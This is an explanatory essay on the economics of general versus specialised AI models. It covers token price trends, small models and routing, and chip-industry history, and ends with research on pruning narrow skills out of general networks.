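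Somebody still has to adapt a shared model to each trade, and the firm that trained it may not be the best one to do this. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, describe the arrangement as a game between a generalist, which builds a general model, and a specialist, which adapts it for one field. The two firms begin by agreeing on δ, the share of the revenue that will go to the generalist. The generalist then brings the model to a performance level α₀, and the specialist improves it to α₁. If r(α₁) is the revenue from the finished product and φ₀ and φ₁ are the two firms' costs, their profits are

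generalist: δ r(α₁) − φ₀(α₀)
specialist: (1 − δ) r(α₁) − φ₁(α₁; α₀).

In the paper's example, the firms agree that the generalist will take 80% of what the product earns. The generalist builds the model to a level of 21, and the specialist improves it to 25. If the product earns 25, the generalist receives 20 and the specialist 5, and each pays its own costs from its share.

The generalist doesn't always gain by demanding a larger share of the revenue, because a specialist that keeps little of it has little reason to improve the product. Suppose, using invented costs, that revenue equals performance, that the generalist pays α₀² to reach performance α₀, and that the specialist pays a quarter of the square of its improvement. If the generalist's share is δ, it does best by building to δ/2, and the specialist does best by adding 2(1 − δ). If the generalist takes all the revenue, the specialist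 adds nothing, performance reaches 0.5, and the generalist's profit is 0.25. If they split the revenue equally, performance reaches 1.25 and the generalist's profit rises to about 0.56.

Laufer and colleagues find that, when there are many fields, each potential specialist will contribute (improve the model before selling it), free-ride (sell it as it is) or abstain (decide that its field isn't worth serving). The restaurant bot made from a rented model and a short prompt is close to free-riding, and such products are likely to have far more breadth than they need. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how common each response is. Sellers of general models also tend to charge for the amount of text processed, not for a share of the customer's revenue. But the game explains why a market can have a few general models and many narrow products built on them.

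### How fast are prices falling?

The break-even point depends on current prices, which have been changing quickly. Researchers disagree about how quickly, mostly because they hold different things constant.

AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), the research organisation Epoch AI tracked the price per token of models that could match leading models' scores on six standard tests. The price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the score. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell by a factor of 40 a year. The data run from April 2023 to March 2025, and Epoch was unsure whether the fastest falls, which were also the most recent, would continue.

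However, some models use far more tokens than others to finish the same work. If the price per token halves but a newer model uses three times as many tokens, the customer's bill rises by half. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, allowed for this by multiplying the number of tokens a model used on a benchmark by the price of those tokens at the time. They found that the price of reaching a given score in science, mathematics or programming fell by 5 to 10 times a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Their figure is lower than Epoch's, which may be because they counted tokens, covered a later period and included many more models per benchmark.

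In the same paper, Gundlach and colleagues also grouped models by their scores on the science benchmark and found that the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest group but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Many routine jobs need only modest capability, so their costs may be falling much more slowly than the headline figures, although a low score on graduate-level science is only a rough stand-in for a routine job. The paper also found that the price of running the best models of the day rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because these models were larger and did more reasoning. A firm that always moves to the newest top model may therefore save nothing.

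The slowest estimated price decline comes from Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, who built a price index for AI services like those statisticians use for computers. The index combines models' posted prices with a capability scale based on thousands of benchmark scores. Zhu estimates that the price per token for a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Other reasonable ways of handling errors in the capability scale give central estimates from 29% to 59%. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found similar rates. The price of economy models halved every 1.10 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years, or annual falls of about 47% and 36%.

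Zhu covers models of every quality, while Epoch and Gundlach's team look for the cheapest way to reach a given score. This difference can't fully explain the gap, because prices for the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data also fell by only 37% or 57% a year, depending on how capable the models had to be. The studies also cover different months. Half of the total decline in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, when new models went on sale, and the index didn't fall at all between January and July 2026.

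The posted prices of models that were already on sale fell by only about 7% a year. Nearly all the savings went to customers who switched models. If our restaurant chain had written its prompt for one model and never switched, its price per order would hardly have changed. To get the lower price, it would have had to test a newer model on its difficult orders and perhaps rewrite the prompt.

Zhu's data are less clear on whether the price of a completed task has fallen. The first version of the paper reported a result, which Zhu has since withdrawn. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and the resulting estimates don't show whether the price rose or fell. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the price fell by a factor of 13 a year, based on the cheapest way to reach a given level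 of performance. Zhu's data don't contradict this estimate, because they include only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch used.

*Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about electronic circuits, shows that different price measures can give different results on the same set of questions. The cost of reaching a given overall score fell sharply. But among questions that models had answered correctly both before 2026 and since July 2026, the median cost of a fully correct answer fell only from $0.052 to $0.039. Within each question, the cost of a correct answer rose, because answer length grew faster than token prices fell. The overall median fell because cheaper models had become able to answer correctly.

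Cost trends measured over short periods can look more extreme. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) tested general models on small steps of robot tasks and found that the best average cost per completed step fell from $2.36 to $0.38 in 55 days. That trend rests on only three record-setting results, and the paper treats it as exploratory.

We can put some of these rates into the restaurant example. The chain takes 18.25 million orders a year, so at the original prices the specialised system saves it about $164,000 a year. If both per-use prices fall steadily, that saving shrinks every year, and even over unlimited time it adds up to a fixed sum. With a continuous rate of decline r, the sum is the first year's rate of saving divided by r. The chain has to recover $195,000:

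| Yearly change in both per-use prices | Most the chain could ever save | Time to recover $195,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | No limit | 14 months |
| Fall of 40% | About $322,000 | 22 months |
| Fall to a fifth | About $102,000 | Never |
| Fall to a thirteenth | About $64,000 | Never |

If prices fall by a factor of more than about 2.3 a year, the chain should never build the $200,000 system. At Zhu's slower rate, it should build the system, provided that it lasts about two years without expensive retraining. Researchers therefore disagree enough about the rate to reverse the decision. Their disagreement matters much less for the $20,000 fine-tuned model, which would recover its extra cost within six weeks even at the fastest rate in the table.

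The table's cost figures for the specialised system are probably too low, because they are based on its running cost falling as quickly as the general model's. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone cut costs threefold each year, and a firm that keeps its old model misses most of that. If the general model's price fell fivefold a year while the specialised system's stayed at $0.001, renting the general model would cost no more per order after about 17 months.

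### The case for small models

So far the example has used a large general model, but firms can also rent or download small ones. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from the chip company NVIDIA, argues that small models should do most of the work inside AI agents. It calls a model small if it can run on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user. In 2025 this meant most models with fewer than ten billion parameters, the numbers that are set during training.

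According to the paper, agents use only a small part of a large language model's skills. An agent that handles customer refunds might call a model dozens of times to sort a message, extract an order number or fill in a form, and engineers write long prompts to confine the model to these tasks. A small model with suitable fine-tuning could do many of them. By the paper's estimate, serving a model with seven billion parameters takes between a tenth and a thirtieth of the time, energy and computation of serving one with 70 to 175 billion. Engineers can also fine-tune a small model in a few hours of processor time, and can train it to produce a single output format so that it is less likely to return something the surrounding software can't read.

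The paper also describes how a firm could move from a large model to small ones. The firm would record its agent's requests and the answers it gets, then remove private information. Next, it would group similar requests, choose a small model for each group, and fine-tune that model on the recorded examples. About 10,000 to 100,000 examples are usually enough. The small model can learn by imitating the large model's answers, a method called distillation. The firm can repeat the process as its work changes.

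A firm following this plan doesn't have to guess n in advance. It can start with the general model, find out which requests are common, and pay for specialisation only where there are enough of them. The general model also supplies training examples for its replacement, which lowers F. If many firms did this, narrow jobs would normally start with general models, and the busiest would later move to smaller models.

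The NVIDIA paper acknowledges that economies of scale might still favour large models. Servers for a specialised model are harder to keep busy. A restaurant bot, for example, gets many requests at lunchtime and few at four in the morning. A company that rents one model to thousands of customers can use the quiet hours to serve others. A firm that runs its own model also has to pay people to maintain it. The paper says the "jury is still out" on whether these costs outweigh the savings, and that the answer varies by case. It also attributes the popularity of large models to habit and the large sums already invested in data centres, but avoiding the need to hire two engineers may be a good reason to rent.

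Small models have improved. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) found that the cheapest current models matched the best models of three months earlier on most tests of professional and agent work. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) compared models on one narrow job, the automatic scoring of written responses, using March 2026 prices. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4 Mini, came close to the best accuracy at $0.27 and $0.95 per thousand calls, while Google's much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview cost about $4. More reasoning from the larger GPT-5.4 models raised the cost without a matching gain in accuracy.

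These prices are a problem for anyone who wants to build a specialised system from scratch. A rented small model costs $0.27 per thousand calls, so even a specialised system that cost nothing to run would need more than 720 million uses to recover an extra $195,000. The best alternative to a large general model for a simple job may therefore be a small general model, which is still much broader than the job requires.

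Cheap models from well-known companies aren't always the best value. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) compared the success rates and costs of 24 models on 690 office tasks, such as sending emails. Nine models from five companies completed more than 80% of the tasks. Most of the budget models from Western companies did worse than other models a buyer could get for the same money.

### Sending each request to the right model

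With routing, a firm can use software to send easy requests to a cheap model and harder ones to an expensive model. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends small models as the default and large ones for difficult cases such as long chains of reasoning or decisions that affect safety.

One simple arrangement tries the cheap model first and passes the request on if that model fails. If the cheap model costs c_s per request, the large one costs c_g, and a fraction p of requests needs both, the average cost is

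c_s + p × c_g.

With c_s = $0.001, c_g = $0.01 and p = 10%, the average cost is $0.002, a fifth of the cost of using the large model every time. This also makes a custom system harder to justify, because the specialised bot in our example would save only $0.001 per order and need 195 million orders to break even.

Real questions seem to vary enough for routing to help. In *Razavi-Bench*, models could reliably answer nearly two-thirds of the questions for about a cent each. Answering all 150 questions cost less than $3 for a score of about 88%, and roughly $8 for about 95%. Reaching the top score, 3.5 points higher, cost another $20. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* found that no single model was best at everything in 2026, and a simple router could pick the best one for each kind of task.

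It is hard to identify difficult requests before a model gets them wrong. If a cheap model misses the remark about sesame and takes the order with high confidence, the router won't pass the request on. A firm can send every message that mentions an allergy to the large model, but it has to think of that rule in advance, and customers will mention allergies in ways it didn't anticipate. The harder such cases are to spot, the more requests the firm will send to the large model to be safe, and p rises. In this arrangement, routing stops saving money when p reaches 90%.

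Routing also leaves some surplus capability. The cheap model that handles most orders has less to spare, but the system still includes a very capable model that can write an essay if a customer gets it to.

### Speed, energy and running on the device

Some products can't use a remote model. A car needs an answer even in a tunnel with no signal, and a clinic may not want patients' records to leave the building. The NVIDIA paper cites software that runs small models on a home computer's graphics processor, which lets them work offline, respond faster and keep data under the user's control. With a local model, the buyer pays once for the hardware rather than for each request. The device's memory and power limit the model's size, and the smallest products use microcontrollers, simple single-chip computers that cannot hold a modern language model.

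Speed can rule out a model whose price is acceptable. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, the slowest model completed 7.1 steps an hour. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 completed 35.5 steps an hour at $1.22 per completed step, and succeeded at 38.2% of steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 31.5 an hour at $1.67 each, and succeeded at 42.5%. No model was best on cost, speed and success together. Even the faster models would be much too slow for a warehouse robot that picks up boxes all day. A small model trained for that one movement could have a speed advantage that cheaper tokens would not remove.

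Energy matters mostly for devices with batteries. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives about 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per token of output, depending on the size of the model. A 200-token reply would then use 0.02 to 0.4 watt-hours, and 50,000 orders a day, with one reply each, would use 1 to 20 kilowatt-hours. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost at most $3 a day, so the chain would have little reason to choose a small model to save energy. A phone battery holds perhaps 15 watt-hours. At the same rates, one charge would cover about 750 replies from the most efficient model but only 37 from the least efficient.

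### What firms buy

There is less evidence about how firms use models than about what they pay for them. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that no single model dominated across all uses and that a growing share of firms used more than one, though most firms still did most of their work with a single model. The researchers thought this looked more like firms trying out alternatives than relying on several models permanently. If so, the elaborate mixtures of models that the NVIDIA paper recommends were still uncommon.

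Price alone doesn't seem to decide which model a firm chooses. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis reported in a 2026 follow-up in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that open models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones, whose developers don't release the trained network. Many firms still buy closed models. They may want better support, a simpler contract or a supplier that their security staff have already approved, and for a small job the price difference may be less than the cost of the staff time needed to discuss it.

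A firm that uses one model for everything has to choose one that can handle its hardest job. If the legal department needs a model that can compare two contracts, the same model may also sort the post. That model might still be a small one, and the findings don't include how much of its work is routine.

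## What do computer chips show about general parts in simple products?

Electronics manufacturers have been choosing between general and specialised parts for more than fifty years, so their record is much longer than the AI market's. They have often put general processors in simple products, for reasons that only partly apply to language models.

### How a calculator order led to a general processor

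In April 1969, the Japanese maker of Busicom calculators hired Intel, then a small maker of memory chips, to make chips for its next machines. Intel's *Announcing a New Era of Integrated Electronics*, a short company history, puts the order at twelve custom chips. Faggin, Hoff and colleagues, four engineers on the project, count seven types in their 1996 account. They also report that Busicom's design already kept some instructions in read-only memory (ROM), which holds a program permanently, because the company meant to use the same chips in desktop calculators, cash registers and bank teller machines. This complicates the usual story, in which Busicom wanted fixed circuits and Intel thought of programming.

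Ted Hoff, Intel's liaison with the Busicom engineers, was surprised at how complicated the calculator's logic was compared with the general-purpose computers he had used. The chips also needed so many connections that their packaging alone might exceed the budget, and Intel had few people who could design them. Hoff suggested a simpler processor with longer programs. A processor that can only add and shift digits can still multiply by following a stored list of additions and shifts, so nobody has to design a multiplying circuit.

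Busicom's managers chose this design in October 1969. It had four types of chip: one for programs (the ROM), one for data, one for connections to other equipment, and a processor, the 4004. To offer a calculator with square roots, Busicom could add one more ROM chip without changing the processor. One processor design plus software did work that would otherwise have needed several circuit designs.

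Intel's 4004 chip was general but not powerful. It had about 2,300 transistors and ran roughly 100,000 instructions a second, and Intel's staff worried that customers who were used to minicomputers would find it too weak. Intel made the chip general to save design work, and it was simpler than the specialised chips it replaced.

At first Busicom had exclusive rights to the chips, and many people at Intel thought the 4004 was good mainly for calculators. Federico Faggin, who led the chip's design, tried to persuade them otherwise by using one to control a chip-testing machine. In May 1971, with Busicom in financial trouble, Intel bought back the right to sell the chip for other uses by returning Busicom's $60,000 investment. Intel could then spread the design cost over many products, as the seller of a general AI model spreads the cost of training. By 1996, according to Faggin and colleagues,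 the calculator's computing functions would have cost about half a cent to manufacture.

### Spare computing power in cheap products

In 2025 Bogdan Ionescu, an engineer who had been collecting disposable vapes (e-cigarettes) for their batteries, hosted a website on the microcontroller from one of them. *This Vape Web Server Is Not Vaporware* reports that he found general microcontrollers in newer models where he had expected custom chips. The one he used has a clock speed of 24 megahertz, 24 kilobytes of storage and 3 kilobytes of working memory, according to Hackaday's *Hosting A Website On A Disposable Vape* (2025). A page could load in 160 milliseconds, according to CNX Software's *Converting a disposable vape into a web server* (2025).

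The developer Forrest Heller compared three phone chargers with the computer that guided Apollo 11 to the Moon in 1969. His figures, from a table on dotat.at, look like this beside the vape's:

| Device | Clock speed | Working memory |
|---|---|---|
| Google 18-watt charger | 10 MHz | 512 bytes |
| Huawei 40-watt charger | 22.7 MHz | 0.75 KB |
| Disposable vape | 24 MHz | 3 KB |
| Anker two-port charger | 48 MHz | 8 KB |
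| Apollo guidance computer | 1.024 MHz | About 4 KB |

All four modern chips have much faster clocks than the Apollo computer, but only the chip in the Anker charger has more working memory. Clock speed is also a rough measure, because processors do different amounts of work per tick. In remarks quoted by ScienceAlert, Heller cautioned that some chargers are less capable than the Apollo computer.

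The surplus costs the manufacturer very little because the chip is cheap. *The cheapest flash microcontroller you can buy is actually an Arm* (2023) gave a price of about 10 cents for the family that includes the vape's chip. A chip company pays for the design once and sells the chip to makers of many different products. Hackaday's *Bespoke Processors Might Soon Power Your Artisanal Devices* explains that a microwave oven also uses only a fraction of its processor's power, because a mass-produced 50-cent processor costs less than designing a special one.

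In *Bespoke Processors for Applications with Ultra-low Area and Power Constraints*, Cherupalli, Duwe and colleagues (2017) ran a range of small programs on the design of a simple microcontroller and found that each program left about 30% to 60% of the gates (the chip's basic logic circuits) idle. Removing every gate that a given program could never use cut the chip's area by 62% and its power use by 50% on average, without slowing it down. But even if a ten-cent chip's price fell in proportion to its area, the maker would save only about six cents.

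Manufacturers economise when they can. Chips that can be programmed only once cost as little as 4 cents in 2023, and makers of simple devices often used them even though engineers found them annoying to work with. In 1995, more than half of all new microcontrollers were still about as capable as the 4004 and its companion chips. These buyers chose cheap parts that could do the job rather than paying for spare power, and over the decades such parts became faster than the Apollo computer.

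### Selling a product with functions disabled

Some manufacturers build a capable product and then stop the customer from using all of it. In 1990 IBM released a cheaper laser printer that ran at half the speed of its existing one. The University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017) recounts how PC Magazine found that the printers were identical, except that the cheaper one contained a few extra chips, which slowed it down and added to IBM's parts costs.

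Economists call such products damaged goods. In *Damaged Goods*, Deneckere and McAfee (1996) explain them as a form of price discrimination, or charging different customers different prices. They say the practice can leave nobody worse off.

Suppose a printer costs $200 to make, and slowing it down costs another $10. A hundred offices would each pay up to $1,000 for the fast printer or $500 for the slow one, while a hundred households would each pay up to $450 for the fast one or $400 for the slow one. If the company sells only the fast printer, it does best to charge $1,000, which only the offices will pay, and it makes a profit of $80,000. If it sells the fast printer for $880 and the slow one for $390, the offices still prefer the fast one, the households buy the slow one, and the profit rises to $86,000. Each office also pays $120 less than before, and each household gets a printer for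 $10 less than the most it would have paid.

A shared production line can make the strategy cheaper but isn't required. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, describes a Sharp DVD player with a control hidden on one version. Sharp could manufacture both versions on a large scale and still sell them as different products. But McAfee notes that firms sometimes reduce quality this way "even absent a cost saving".

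Intel's 486SX processor, released in 1991, was a 486DX with its floating-point unit disabled. That unit speeds up arithmetic with decimals, and most word processors and databases of the time had little use for it. According to a persistent rumour, the 486SX was a way to sell 486DX chips with faulty floating-point units. OS/2 Museum's *Lies, Damn Lies, and Wikipedia* casts doubt on this because the 486DX had been shipping in volume since late 1989, and faults should have been most common in the first 18 months, before there was a 486SX to sell. Someone who anonymously claimed to have worked on the chip said that Intel permanently disabled the units after production. Nobody has confirmed this account, but it fits the dates better.

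An AI company could do much the same by selling one model at several prices with different restrictions. A restriction that is only a written instruction is more like Sharp's hidden control than Intel's disabled circuit, because anyone who gets around the instruction can still use the ability.

### When a specialised chip pays

Thompson and Spanuth (2019), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, argue that computing has been moving back towards specialised chips, largely because general ones began improving more slowly. When general chips were improving quickly, they could overtake a specialised design within a few years of a firm spending millions on it. General processors' performance per dollar rose by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, but by less than 10% a year after 2008.

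The researchers modelled this as a choice between one specialised chip and a series of general chips that together cost the same. Let T be the number of years that the series would last, and r the continuous rate at which general chips improve. The specialised chip's speed stays fixed. Over the whole period it does more work if it starts out faster than the first general chip by a factor of at least

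(e^(rT) − 1) / (rT).

This expression is the average speed of the general chips over the period, relative to the first one's speed. If T is ten years and general chips improve by 48% a year, the specialised chip has to be about 12.6 times as fast as the general chip at the start. If they improve by 8% a year, it only has to be 1.5 times as fast.

Volume matters because it determines how many chips share the design cost, and so how long T is. With a fixed cost of $30 million for a design that uses older manufacturing technology, the model gives these minimum production runs:

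| Initial speed gain | General chips improve 48% a year | General chips improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1,000,000 chips | 81,000 chips |
| 10 times | 167,000 chips | 27,000 chips |
| 100 times | 83,000 chips | 15,000 chips |

Similarly, the restaurant chain's custom system made sense only if the price of general models fell slowly. The chip thresholds also leave out the cost of rewriting software, which the researchers estimate at about $11 a line, or roughly $1 million for a program of 100,000 lines.

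Only some calculations gain much from special hardware. Thompson and Spanuth list four helpful properties: the chip can do many steps at once, the steps follow a regular pattern, they rarely need data from memory, and they don't require many digits of precision. In *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, Dally, Turakhia and Han report that their chip for assembling genome sequences is up to 15,000 times faster than an ordinary processor at one assembly task. Thompson and Spanuth worry that jobs suited to special chips will move into a "fast lane", while jobs that don't suit them, or have too few users to pay for them, stay on general chips that are barely improving.

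Neural networks are well suited to specialised chips because they consist largely of multiplications and additions that a chip can do in parallel. Google spent tens of millions of dollars developing its Tensor Processing Unit, which runs only neural networks, and judged that the savings on data centres justified the expense. The chip specialises in a kind of arithmetic, so it can run a network that translates contracts as easily as one that recognises cats. It therefore isn't evidence that AI models will be narrow, and specialised hardware has helped to make very general models affordable.

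Vapes seem to have gone the other way, from custom chips to general ones, and the model helps to explain why. A chip that calculates a hundred times faster would not make a vape any better at heating liquid, so extra speed gives the maker no reason to pay for a custom design.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

The vape's chip could run a web server only after Ionescu put new software on it and made it imitate a dial-up modem, so that a computer could communicate with it through the USB port. Someone who only inhales from the vape will never come across its spare capacity. A language model already has its spare skills, and a customer can often use them by typing a request in ordinary words, so misuse is a more practical worry with a chatbot than with a charger.

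The product around a language model partly determines how easily people can use the model's skills. If a company uses a model only to sort incoming letters, and its software accepts only "complaint", "order" or "other" from the model, a letter writer can't get an essay back. A chatbot with an open text box has no such barrier.

Chips and language models also differ in running costs. A vape maker pays for the surplus capability once, when it buys the chip. Idle gates draw some power, as Cherupalli and colleagues point out, which matters in a medical implant with a tiny battery but hardly at all in a charger plugged into the wall. In a standard language model, by contrast, nearly every parameter is used to produce every token, including those that mostly help with poetry or programming. Some newer designs use only part of the network for each token, which reduces the computation, but the computer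 usually still has to keep the whole model in memory.

At the invented prices used earlier, the restaurant chain would pay $500 a day for the general model or $50 for the specialised one. It would pay the extra $450 every day, while the vape maker pays its six cents only once per vape. Chips are therefore a better guide to AI systems that people use occasionally than to those that handle millions of requests.

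The comparison is also better evidence for surplus breadth (more kinds of ability than the job needs) than for surplus level (more skill than it needs). A charger contains a general-purpose processor, but not a data-centre one. The closest equivalent in AI is a small, cheap general model, not the most powerful system available. Still, the Apollo comparison shows that even a cheap part can become very capable if the whole technology improves.

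Removing surplus capability from an AI system is also a different problem from removing it from a chip. Cherupalli and colleagues treated every input to a chip's program as unknown and traced which gates could ever switch, which gave them a complete list of the gates they could remove. Just watching which gates the program used wouldn't have been safe, because different inputs changed the set of active gates by up to 13%. Their method worked because each chip ran one fixed program made of exact instructions. A restaurant bot has to interpret whatever its customers type, and its engineers have no comparable list of the parts of its network that it will never use to take orders.

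## Can a strong narrow system be trained alone, or cut out of a general one?

Engineers who want a narrow system can train a new network on only the job, or take a general model and try to remove whatever the job doesn't need.

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried both training narrow systems alone and cutting them out of general ones. At the time, the best AI systems in any one field were general. They looked for difficulties in how neural networks learn and store skills. They also had practical motives, since a coding assistant carries a lot of knowledge it never uses, and a smaller system without that knowledge might be cheaper to run, easier to check and less dangerous.

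### Learning a hard task without the easier ones

A child who has never learned to add will struggle with long multiplication, however many problems she sees. Michaud and colleagues suspected that neural networks can have the same difficulty, and built an artificial task to test this.

The task is to compute parity, which is 0 if a set of bits (ones and zeros) contains an even number of ones and 1 if it contains an odd number. Each input begins with control bits, which select one or more subtasks, followed by task bits, which hold the data. The answer to each subtask is the parity of the bits at a few fixed positions among the task bits, and the network must learn these positions from examples. When several control bits are on, the answer is the parity of the bits at all the selected subtasks' positions together.

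Suppose there are two control bits and six task bits. Subtask A depends on positions 1 and 4, and subtask B depends on positions 2 and 6. With the task bits 101101, the answers are:

| Control bits | Subtask | Positions that count | Bits there | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 1, 4 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 01 | B | 2, 6 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 11 | A and B together | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |

The answer to the composite task is 0 if the answers to the two simple tasks, A and B, match and 1 if they differ. A network that can already do A and B therefore has very little left to learn.

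In the main experiment, four simple subtasks each depended on four of the 64 task bits, and a composite task combined all four subtasks, so it depended on 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the five tasks. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion samples, typically in fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within 2 billion samples. Only a fifth of the mixture's examples were composite, so the mixture's advantage didn't come from more practice at the composite task.

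The composite task is so hard to learn directly because knowing only some of the positions doesn't help predict the parity. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than chance, because the remaining bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a 1 reverses the answer. Training relies on many small improvements, but here almost no small change helps. There are about 489 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64 but only 635,376 ways to choose four, which gives some idea of how much easier the simple subtasks are, although a network doesn't try the choices one at a time.

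Michaud and colleagues think that the successful networks compute the four simple parities in their first layer and combine them in the next. Consistent with this, only 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) learned the composite task, and they learned it more slowly. Widening that layer to match the two-layer network's parameter count didn't help, as only 16 of 40 succeeded. But computing the parities in one layer and combining them in the next can't be the whole explanation, because even the single-layer networks did better when trained on the mixture than networks that saw only composite examples.

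The broad training in this experiment added only the four simple subtasks that make up the composite one, and nothing as unrelated as Roman history or cookery. The result therefore suggests that a system needs practice at the parts of a hard skill, not that it needs practice at everything. Michaud and colleagues also call their task "fairly contrived" and don't know whether the effects are as strong in real work. They point out that developers can train a self-driving car without a broad collection of text.

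A driving company can find the components of its hard cases in its own data, since its cars record empty roads and simple junctions as well as chaotic ones. This is harder for language. The restaurant customer who wrote "unless the sauce is the problem" used a conditional, referred to an earlier order and relied on some knowledge of what goes into sauces. A chain's old orders probably contain too few examples to teach each of these separately, and nobody could list everything to add. Training on a huge range of text supplies many of the components without anyone having to identify them.

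### Systems trained on one subject

Some subjects are self-contained enough that a developer can still try training a model on them alone. In *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called Mini-Enedina only on calculations about power transmission shafts. The calculations use Timoshenko beam theory, which describes how a loaded beam bends and shears. The model has 37.5 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The word "monotropic" comes from a theory that autistic people concentrate their attention on a few interests.

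The researchers generated 60,000 problems in Portuguese, each with Python code that solved it and numerical results that had passed several checks. The easiest problems were about how far a shaft would bend, harder ones were about stress, and the hardest were about metal fatigue. Early in training, 70% of the examples came from the easiest level, and the researchers gradually raised the share of the other two until all three were equal. So even this very narrow system was trained on easier tasks from its own field, as the successful parity networks were.

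On 6,000 problems kept out of training, all the model's outputs passed automatic checks of their structure and numerical grounding. The model was less reliable at ending its answers correctly, doing so on only 85% of the hardest problems. When the researchers asked it about history or literature, it repeated itself and produced nothing coherent. They would have preferred it to decline, but a user would see at once that the output was useless.

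Mini-Enedina shows that a small model can learn a well-defined kind of calculation without general text, but it doesn't show that narrow training made the model better. Leitão Filho and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare it with a general model fine-tuned on the same 60,000 problems. Such a model might have done equally well, which would mean the good results came from the clean data. No engineer assessed the answers. The test problems also came from the same generator as the training problems, so they may have been easier than questions engineers would write themselves.

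The subject was also unusually convenient, because conventional software could already solve the problems and generate as many correct examples as the researchers wanted. Most narrow jobs have no such source of examples. A restaurant chain, for instance, has no software that can generate realistic customer requests along with the correct interpretation of each one.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared specialised models with a general one on a narrow task, marking which tokens (words or parts of words) in a text are about medicine. They scored each model by F1, which is 1 if the model marks every medical token and nothing else. A general-purpose model with 395 million parameters scored 0.794. Their own model, which had about a sixth as many parameters and was trained on educational web pages, scored 0.808, and a later, larger version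 scored 0.856.

Most of that gain came from better design and greater size. When Rathi and Radford replaced half of the web pages with medical papers, the score rose only from 0.830 to 0.834, and on a second set of documents it fell slightly. All their models also learned from plenty of non-medical text. A small model can be the better choice for a narrow job, but this comparison doesn't show that it should learn only about that job.

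### Cutting a skill out of a general network

If a narrow skill does need broad training, a developer could train a general network once and then extract the skill. The obvious method is pruning, which means removing parts of a trained network, usually to make it smaller. If each skill had its own neurons (the network's basic computing units), an engineer could easily make a narrow system by deleting all the others.

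Researchers have found that a single neuron in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation, called superposition, is that a network has to represent more features of the world than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over many neurons that it also uses for other features.

Michaud and colleagues found a similar mixture in their parity networks. They trained networks on two unrelated families of subtasks and then tried to keep only the composite task of one family. They removed each neuron in turn, measured how much the network's error on the wanted task changed, and deleted the neurons that mattered least. They then briefly retrained the network to repair the damage. Even after deleting as many neurons as they could without harming the wanted task, they could often recover some performance on the unwanted one. The result varied a great deal between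 networks that differed only in their random starting values, and in some of them pruning separated the two families cleanly.

The researchers could make the separation more reliable by training the network further on the wanted task with a penalty for using many neurons. If g is the group of parameters belonging to one neuron and θ_i are the values of those parameters, the penalty is proportional to

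R = Σ_g √(Σ_(i in g) θ_i²).

A neuron with two parameters of 3 and 4 adds 5, the square root of the sum of their squares, to the penalty R. Shrinking both parameters to a tenth of their size cuts this to 0.5, and shrinking them to zero removes the last 0.5. Without the square root, the penalty would fall from 25 to 0.25 in the first step and by only another 0.25 in the second, so it would leave many neurons small but active. R keeps falling at the same rate as a neuron shrinks, which pushes neurons that the task doesn't need all the way to zero. After applying this penalty, Michaud and colleagues could prune more heavily, and they could not recover the unwanted task at any level of pruning.

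They then turned to more realistic jobs. They made small networks that only had to recognise even handwritten digits, with at least 97% accuracy. Pruning a general digit-recognition network took fewer examples than training a new network from scratch or distilling one from the general network. It was also the only method that reliably produced networks with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

For language models, the narrow job was predicting the next token in Python programs. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general model from Meta with about a billion parameters, and retrained what was left on Python. They also trained new networks on Python from scratch and distilled others from a larger Llama model. To reach a given accuracy at the same size, the pruned model needed far less data than either alternative. This comparison doesn't count Meta's original training of Llama, but anyone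 can download Llama, so a developer who wants a small Python model doesn't have to repeat that training. The researchers call the finding tentative because they didn't fully tune each method.

Another of their findings makes it doubtful that pruning had extracted a particular part of Llama. Removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed to matter least for Python. In one comparison, they used each method to remove half the neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. The carefully pruned model did better at first, but the gap closed with retraining. When the carefully pruned model had returned to the original model's error of about 1.3, the randomly pruned model's error was 1.301.

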